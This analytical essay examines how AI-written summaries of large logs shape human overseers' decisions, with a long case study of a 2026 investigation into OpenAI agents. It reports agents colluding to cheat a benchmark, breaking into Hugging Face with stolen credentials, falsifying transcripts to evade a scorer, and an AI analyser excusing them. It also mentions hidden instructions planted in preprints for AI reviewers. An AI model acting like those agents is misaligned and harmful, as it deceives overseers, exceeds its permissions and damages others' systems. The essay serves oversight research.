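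These cases show that a firm can comply with a disclosure rule and still leave its customers uninformed, but they don't establish that the banks meant to do so. Cautious lawyers would also produce 111 pages, and company reports in general have been getting longer. The average annual report of an American public company grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to figures that Jin and colleagues cite.

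Courts have had to deal with deliberate flooding in lawsuits, where each side can demand documents from the other. In 1980 the United States amended its federal rules of civil procedure because parties were apparently obscuring the significance of critical documents by mixing them with others. Rule 34 now requires a party to hand over documents either as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organised and labelled to match the request. The rule puts the sorting on the side that knows what the documents contain.

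The first of those options leaves a gap, because a company's ordinary filing system may make relevant records hard to find. In *Kozlowski v. Sears* (1976), lawyers for a boy whose pyjamas had caught fire asked the retailer for records of similar accidents. Sears replied that it filed complaints by customers' names, so it could not easily find the ones about pyjamas. The court ruled that a company cannot escape its duty to produce records by keeping them in a way that hides what they contain. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require developers to keep logs that an outsider can search, and to decide how to make them searchable before anything has gone wrong.

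Unlike the official, a litigant also has a lawyer with the time and the motive to read what the other side discloses. The official has only an afternoon to read the material herself, unless a machine reads it for her.

### When a machine does the reading

Flooding becomes much harder when reading takes little effort. If an AI reduces the official's effort per title from 0.1 to 0.001, searching 300 items takes 0.15 units of effort, and the sender would need about 12,000 items, far more than before, to make the search not worthwhile. The sender may well produce that many, since an AI can also write filler with little effort. A computer would also have beaten every sender in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because it can add up 20 numbers without a mistake.

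Splitting a plan into many parts should also hide less, as long as the AI knows how the parts fit together. But a sender who controls what goes into the record might respond by putting less into it. In Dall'Ara's model, the sender reveals less when reading is free, because he no longer has to make his message worth the reader's effort. Rules about what an AI system must log would then matter more than rules about how many pages to hand over.

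The official can still study only three of the 300 items herself. If an AI picks them, her chance of seeing the backup test is no longer 1%. The chance is close to 100% if the AI selects what she would want to know, but it can be zero if training has biased the AI towards approval.

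## How the party that summarises comes to steer the decision

When an AI picks three items out of 300 for the official, she receives its conclusion that the other 297 don't matter, but not the evidence for it. James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence, then passes on the inferences instead of the evidence.

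Suppose ten engineers each examine a different part of the grid plan. Each is 95% sure that his part is ready and reports "ready". Their manager combines the reports into "all parts ready". If the parts are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is only about 60%, but the manager's message leaves out the engineers' uncertainty.

The official can reject the message if she distrusts the manager, but she can't correct it without the engineers' evidence. March and Simon concluded that the recipient has to judge such a message mainly by what she knows about its source. Whoever drew the conclusions from the evidence therefore gains influence over the decision, which Aghion and Tirole later called real authority.

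### Two accurate briefs from one log

An interpreter can have this influence without writing anything false. The invented log below records tests of whether the backup takes over when the main system fails.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March to 20 May | 54 tests at normal load. Backup took over in all 54. |
| 21 May | 6 tests at peak load. Backup took over in 4 and failed in 2. |
| 22 May | Engineer replaced a relay. Cause of failures not confirmed. |
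| 23 May | 2 tests at peak load. Backup took over in both. |
| 24 May | Low-charge warning from a battery. Cleared after sensor reset. |
| 25 May | Launch set for 1 July if approved by 29 May. Demand expected to peak in mid-July. |

One interpreter sends the official this brief: "The backup took over in 60 of 62 tests. An engineer replaced a relay after two failures in May, and the backup has worked in every test since. The plan needs approval by 29 May to launch on time." She would probably approve the plan.

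Another interpreter sends her this brief: "The backup failed in a quarter of its tests at peak load. Nobody has confirmed the cause, and the backup has been tested only twice since the repair. Demand should peak two weeks after launch." She would probably refuse. Yet a checker who compared each sentence with the log would pass both briefs.

The interpreters included different facts in their briefs. The brief favouring approval omits that the failures happened at peak load and that nobody knows the cause, while the other omits 54 successful tests. Neither mentions the battery warning, so the official wouldn't learn of it even if she read both.

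The interpreters also merged the tests differently. The same two failures give a failure rate of 3% across all the tests and 25% across the peak-load tests alone. The figure she needs depends on whether she is worried about an ordinary day or the busiest day in July, and each interpreter has made that choice for her.

Each brief opens with its main figure, which affects how the rest reads. The new relay sounds like a fix for a small problem after "60 of 62", but like a guess after "failed in a quarter".

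The approving brief also sounds more certain than the log justifies. Even if the new relay made no difference and the backup still failed one time in three at peak load, the backup would pass two tests in a row 44% of the time. The approving brief also stresses the approval deadline, which makes waiting look risky, while the other brief stresses the July peak, which makes launching look risky.

### How AI summaries depart from their sources

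*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested whether AI summaries broaden conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models texts from leading science and medical journals and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

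Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When researchers asked only for summaries, broad conclusions appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the count to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 93 for Llama 3.3, but lowered it to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models' summaries never differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

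Human experts did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. University press offices might have done worse than these experts.

The researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were justified. A change of tense is often harmless, but it would matter to the official if "the backup took over in 54 tests at normal load" became "the backup is reliable". *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that the AI models tested rated sweeping scientific statements higher than lay people and scientists did, which is a possible cause of the broader conclusions.

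Summaries can also change a text's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. For three of the four models, the label changed for about 15% of the product reviews and 22 to 25% of the interviews. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and some may have been labelling errors.

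The later published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), also found that about 10% of summaries relied too heavily on the earlier parts of the text. The source texts in the first version were at most a few thousand words long, so these experiments don't show whether a summary would include a failure reported halfway through 10,000 pages. The researchers tried 18 remedies, and some of those that reduced one distortion made another worse. Most of the models were small or already old.

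Stronger models make fewer false statements. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers about research on microbes and cancer, but the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. A model can therefore do better on every test for false statements and still produce the approving brief about the backup.

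*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) also reports encouraging results, but the remaining errors tended to match the outlet's political leaning. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones.

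*Sci2Pol* (2025) tested models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. Leading models sometimes reduced complex findings to vague descriptions of the topic. When asked to check claims against a paper, they often accepted overstated claims as fully supported. An official who asks a second AI to check a brief might therefore get it back with any exaggerations uncorrected.

### Whether readers act on the slant

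UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy, though the university reports the gap of 32 percentage points as "32% more likely". The researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone of the reviews in extreme ways, so an average summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

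The order of reading also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. After the seller's description, each person read an AI summary and four customer reviews, in one order or the other. The researchers had edited the summaries by hand to make them positive or negative. Reading the summary before the reviews shifted people's opinion of the product in the direction of the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards.

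The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them before or after the summary, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. This supports showing an overseer some of the raw record before the brief. But the raw record in this experiment was only four reviews, while the official has 10,000 pages, and someone would have to choose which of them she reads first.

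Larger experiments found similar effects on political and social opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed topics. Those who also saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support than those who saw none. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events, either written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia. Karell, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, said the AI's account could shift opinions even when it was accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade. He called the effects modest but thought they could add up for frequent users.

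AI advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may already know how generous they want to be, which would explain the result, but the official does not know in advance whether the backup works.

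### Why readers adopt the summary

It is sensible to follow a brief that is usually right when checking it takes hours. People with automation bias go further and tend to favour information from an automated system over a human expert's, even when the system is less accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a commentary without new data, Macnamara argues that AI may produce a stronger bias than older machines did because it adapts to its user and imitates expertise.

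She cites a finding that the more useful people think an AI is, the more likely they are to agree with its errors. Other research she cites found that people who felt more responsible for a result relied more on an algorithm. Reminding the official that the decision is hers might therefore not make her check the brief. But experts tend to rely less on such aids, and some people distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans.

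Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice and overlook what the system doesn't mention. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld the predictions most likely to mislead clinicians and left those judgements to them. Withholding them undid part of the harm from inaccurate predictions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions that were present, perhaps because they took the abstention as reassurance. The official is worse off, because she has no indication that the brief has left something out.

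Macnamara describes a related mistake, the "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have considered everything when they have considered only what the AI gave them. Someone who reads all of a two-page brief can easily feel she has covered the subject.

A brief is also easier to accept if it agrees with what its reader already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study with 1,500 participants, found that in 23 of 30 tasks the AI gave significantly more arguments for the side the person already favoured. It gave significantly more for the opposite side in only one task. An official inclined to approve could therefore receive a one-sided brief even if nobody meant to influence her.

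Asking overseers whether they trust their AI would reveal little of this influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for a predetermined ranking by choosing which options to compare and which criteria to use. The study recommends measuring influence directly, for instance by how far people move from their initial judgement. The official could note her own view after reading a few pages of the log, then track how often the brief changes it and in which direction.

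### Summaries of a model's own reasoning

Most users of reasoning models already see a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. DeepSeek published the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic at first did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2025, however, Google had replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic was using a smaller model to condense Claude 4's longer chains of thought.

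OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw chain of thought, since rivals can train their own models on it. It also wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. It argued that the model must be free to express its thoughts in unaltered form for this to work, so the company should not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. But without that training, the chain of thought may contain things that a company does not want to show the public. Anthropic said that summaries help prevent misuse.

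A company's staff and its monitoring software can read a model's original reasoning, while ordinary customers read a summary. Some outsiders can get more than the summary. Anthropic invited developers who needed the full reasoning to contact its sales team, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning for its 2025 evaluation.

These reasons are defensible, but they give the summary purposes other than accuracy. OpenAI trained o1's summarising model to keep forbidden content out of the summaries. If a chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on a test, a customer would have to rely on the summariser to include it. She couldn't check the summary against the original, whereas the official can at least ask for the page. An outside overseer who can use only the ordinary product is in the customer's position.

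### Writing for the machine that will read

People who write the record can also influence an AI that interprets it, and through the AI, the human overseer. Companies began adapting their writing to machine readers well before chatbots. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang studied the reports that American companies file with their regulator. Automated downloads of these reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies with more machine readers produced files that software could process more easily.

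Companies with many machine readers also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which investors' software could use to score a report's tone. Afterwards, these companies used fewer words from the list, compared with words that only an older, general list counted as negative. This suggests that they were writing for the algorithm, because human readers had no new reason to dislike the words on the 2011 list.

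AI summaries can reward manipulation that was not aimed at them. In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's review summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do. Zhai and Ching found that sellers who manipulated reviews got more positive summaries than comparable sellers, and their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the feature. The researchers had to infer which products were likely to have fake reviews, but several methods gave consistent results.

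Repetition could have the same effect in an agent's logs. If an agent writes "backup check passed" after each of 400 minor steps and records a failure once, a summariser that looks for common themes will favour the passes. An AI interpreter may also accept the agent's account of its own work without checking it, a problem that came up in the Hugging Face investigation.

Wording alone can shift a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave models the same odds described as gains or as losses, in 6,644 sets of questions. The recommendation changed in 32% of the sets, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Usually, switching the wording to losses turned a "yes" into "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into "no". An engineer who writes "held in 75% of peak tests" instead of "failed in 25%" could therefore affect how confident the official's brief sounds.

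Seeing more evidence might make people less easily swayed by a summary's wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost. When they opened at most one card of further information before deciding, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings. When they opened more cards, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the careful ones may have been less sensitive to wording anyway. For the AI models, most of the gaps between the two wordings stayed above 10 points even when the models could open cards.

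In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research preprints contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. At least one author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who leave their work to AI, which many conferences forbid. A person who opened one of these preprints to check the AI's verdict would not normally have noticed the instructions the AI had read.

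### What differs from a human aide

Human aides have long chosen what their superiors read. March and Simon described offices staffed by people, and Churchill depended on Menzies to pick his decrypts. People have governed through imperfect summaries for centuries, so it is fair to ask why AI summaries need special precautions.

The party that summarises can come to steer decisions partly because many overseers may share the same interpreter. Suppose 1,000 officials face the same kind of fault, and an interpreter has a 5% chance of leaving it out of a summary. If each official has her own aide and the aides err independently, about 50 officials will miss the fault, and the other 950 can warn them. If all the officials use one model that treats every case alike, there is a 95% chance that nobody misses the fault and a 5% chance that everyone does. The average number of misses is 50 either way,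 but if everyone misses the fault, nobody can give a warning.

The example exaggerates, because real models vary somewhat from one run to the next. But when Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their tests, the overall tendency to overgeneralise was stable. Using several models might not help much either, because the models in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* tended to omit the same information.

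Whoever controls a shared model can also change every brief at once by editing one instruction. To do this with human aides, they would have to persuade a thousand people, some of whom would object, resign or talk to a journalist. Even if nobody abuses this power, a slant too slight to notice in one brief could affect many decisions.

Because people can test an AI interpreter repeatedly on the same material, an overseer could know its habits more precisely than Churchill could have known those of Menzies. An evaluator can give it the log with the backup failure on page 3, then on page 5,000, then described in softer words, and compare the briefs. A human aide would remember the earlier versions and guess that it was a test. If the model leaves out the failure 5% of the time, 100 independent runs would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one omission.

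These tests reveal only the habits that testers looked for, on logs that resemble the real ones. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use. The results also apply only to the version tested. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, 51 of Llama 2's 100 medical summaries contained a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's, so an official who had tested only the older model would have greatly underestimated how often the newer one did this.

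## An investigation with raw logs: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers had much of what supporters of raw access ask for: the logs of a serious incident, the training to interpret them, and permission to question the company's staff. They still had to leave most of the reading to an AI, and the model they used had taken part in the incident.

In July, OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in the test are impossible to break into in the required way. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored, until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Roughly 95% of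 the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 26, 2026).

### More text than three people could read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of its AI models for free.

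At 30 seconds for each message or file, reading the board alone would take about 583 hours. Three people working six ten-hour days have 180 hours between them. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them. That is more than ten years of full-time reading for three people. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute, which could in principle process the same text in just over three minutes.

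The messages were also hard to understand. In the first one on the board, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", an agent was asking for ideas because its task looked impossible. The investigators kept seeing "PHASEONE" and thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, more than two weeks after they started. Wijk told The Indian Express that by the end they felt conversational in the agents' jargon. Even experts had to put effort into learning to read the record, and Finzi and colleagues complained that V-information leaves out this kind of effort.

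### How GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to turn off the filters that normally restrict the model's work on hacking, because the filters interfered with the analysis.

Much of the analysis followed one procedure. The investigators chose a type of behaviour to look for, such as deceiving humans or trying to warn them. Copies of the model read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once. For each section, the copies listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another copy then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some transcripts further, and reported how common the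 behaviour was, with the most notable examples. The investigators ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts.

The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with passages from many transcripts. The AI had chosen most of these passages, but some were random and OpenAI's researchers had pointed out others. The investigators could not keep up with the AI's reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams, they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

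The investigators could easily check some of the AI's work because they had known answers to compare it with. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the AI helped build a method that estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen the real time. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also gave the investigators the exact times of 20 actions, which confirmed that the method usually worked.

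The investigators had no verified answers about the agents' motives to check their conclusions against. The conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring rests partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labels were also based on chains of thought, which don't always show why a model acted.

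### Errors and a tendency to excuse the agents

The AI made several mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked a copy to search for anything interesting, it found some useful examples, but many of its claims were wrong. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

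False alarms like these are fairly easy to correct, because a person can read the ten passages. The AI's omissions are much harder to notice. The first search for deception did not reveal that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this on their third visit, when they followed up on a deception search and added a search specifically for tampering.

The AI's mistakes also tended to favour the agents. According to Wijk, quoted in The Indian Express, "the dominant thing was it was very credulous", and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed its analysis. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The agent had approval from other agents on the message board. When the investigators had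 another copy of the model review the case, it cited this approval and suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

This tendency weakens one of the most reassuring findings, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. An AI that believes the agents' explanations would probably report little deception even if there was a lot. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that deception was rare, and the company's search for severe deception had found nothing notable, but it wasn't finished. The finding that agents cooperated to cheat is much more reliable, because people can read the messages in which they did it.

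Wijk and colleagues also considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to them. Other copies of the model had joined in activity they knew was out of bounds, and reading about it might have made the copies doing the analysis more likely to side with the agents. The investigators noticed no lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will have one, according to Mother Jones.

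The best argument for using the AI anyway is that the investigators would have understood much less without it. They got somewhat better results by changing the instructions they gave it. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody had the time. They say they are therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

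GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same influence over the investigators as the writer of the two-page brief has over the official. It determined which passages seemed most worth their attention and how serious each one sounded. The investigators were in a stronger position than the official because they could open the passages, repeat a search with different instructions, and ask OpenAI for more data. But they could check only a small part of the AI's output this way.

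### Missing transcripts

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only some of the transcripts. It provided about 80, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators used the message board to test whether this selection was complete, since the transcript of any agent that posted a message should contain the action that posted it. Of 100 randomly sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those.

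OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and gave the investigators the results. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 random messages and traced all but one to an agent in the new set.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned |
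|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, and that most of the activity was probably missing |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had faked some records |

If the investigation had ended after the first two days, as OpenAI originally planned, it would have missed both findings in the last row. The official could run the same test on her 10,000 pages only if she had a second record of the same events, because a log with missing pages can look complete.

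Even in the final set, most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained control of systems that probably allowed them to change or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

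### Transcripts that agents had falsified

Agents had faked the results of some of their own tool calls, so some transcripts included events that had not happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of faked results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7.4%, which confirms the 7% reported in the press.

The 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the 7% figure doesn't cover the rest of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. It is a share of transcripts, not of text, and each affected transcript contained fakes only in some places. The true number of affected transcripts is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the counting, missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

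The faked records the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about changing transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not people. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They faked the records to avoid this check, but ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that OpenAI's scorer did not perform it.

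At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, far more than succeeded. Many wanted to remove existing evidence. The investigators found no sign that any agent had done so by July 13, but a successful deletion might have left no trace. They considered an undetected deletion unlikely, partly because they would have expected to see some less successful attempts as well.

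In this case, the agents' chains of thought were in one respect more reliable than the tool results, which are usually better evidence than an agent's own account. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, and some wrote there that a fake had worked, so a reader could compare them with the tool results and notice the mismatch. Agents with more control over their chains of thought, such as GPT-6 Astra, may be more careful about what they write there.

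The possibility of forgery also makes page references less useful to the official. If an agent that ran the backup tests could change the recorded results, she might check the brief's claim that the backup took over, find the same result on page 5,000, and not know that the backup had failed. The company could give her every page in good faith and still pass on a false record.

The official could rely on the log more if the agent had no way to change it, or if someone else had recorded the same events separately. Hugging Face, for example, kept its own records, and its date for shutting the agents out matches the transcripts. For the power grid, the official could ask for readings from a meter that the agent cannot control.

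### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators had agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

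The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not rerun it to see whether it would do the same again or behave worse in other circumstances.

Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued that intellectual property does not prevent wider access, because outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft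 systems, and those industries care about their intellectual property too.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to support future investigations better. The record of the visits partly supports OpenAI's account. When the investigators proposed a much broader set of data on August 3, OpenAI said collecting it all would take substantial extra time. The investigators revised their proposal, and in mid-August OpenAI supplied most of the data they requested. It also gave them unredacted transcripts, and they found its staff forthcoming.

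The public saw much less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They secured the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

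Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could have this effect without threatening anyone, because it could decide whether to invite them back.

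The investigators could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices, which also made the report harder to check. They added some examples after leaving, relying on notes and the AI's write-ups. In one example, other agents pressed an agent to risk failing its own task to benefit the group. The agent seemed to agree, but the AI's write-up did not make clear whether the agent had gone through with the plan, and the investigators could no longer check the logs.

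Despite these limits, the investigation added a great deal to what OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI published its own 38-page report the same day, based partly on the outside investigators' work. According to the Indian Express, that report covered the whole two months in less depth, while METR's 91-page report gave new details of how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to hide them. The investigators had also shown that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, so the company collected a better one.

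OpenAI's account covers events that the investigators were not allowed to examine. According to ITWeb, the agents turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure after losing access to Hugging Face and continued until July 19, when the company's monitoring flagged them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their assignment did not include checking its claims.

### Later reviews and a lawsuit

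In October, METR and Redwood published a summary of another review, for which each had sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documents, but only while accompanied and on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency in future.

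METR was by then also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

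Some of the questions left out of the Hugging Face investigation may still be answered. Under the November agreements, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which could help explain how training produces such behaviour. California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The allegation concerns the wider pattern that METR's investigators could not examine, and the state can use the lawsuit to demand documents that OpenAI would not choose to share.

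## Checking a summary against the raw record

The investigators at OpenAI could check only a small part of GPT-5.6 Sol's account of the logs. But a right to check can make summaries more accurate even if the overseer hardly ever uses it, because an interpreter steering her toward a particular decision has to make its report convincing enough that she doesn't look at the raw record herself.

### A judge who can open the file

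*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge values a right verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0. The law makes the prosecutor report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order.

Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be wrong 30% of the time. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict exactly the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise one. Out of 100 defendants, he can design it to point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, since Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely.

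She therefore convicts 60 defendants, half of whom are innocent. Acquitting all 60 would also give her 30 wrong verdicts, so the investigation has not helped her, even though she knows exactly how he designed it.

Now suppose she can learn the truth by opening the complete case file. Opening it takes time and effort worth c to her, on a scale where a right verdict is worth 1. If she believes a defendant is guilty with probability q, convicting without looking is worth q to her, and opening the file is worth 1 − c. She convicts without looking only if q is at least 1 − c.

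If c is 0.1, a "guilty" report has to be right 90% of the time. The prosecutor can report all 30 guilty defendants as guilty, but only about 3 innocent ones. He prefers this to sending less accurate reports, because a judge who opened every file would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. In general, the judge convicts 0.3/(1 − c) of all defendants, and a share c of those convictions are wrong, so her error rate is 0.3c/(1 − c).

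| Cost of opening the file | Certainty behind a "guilty" report | Convictions | Wrong verdicts |
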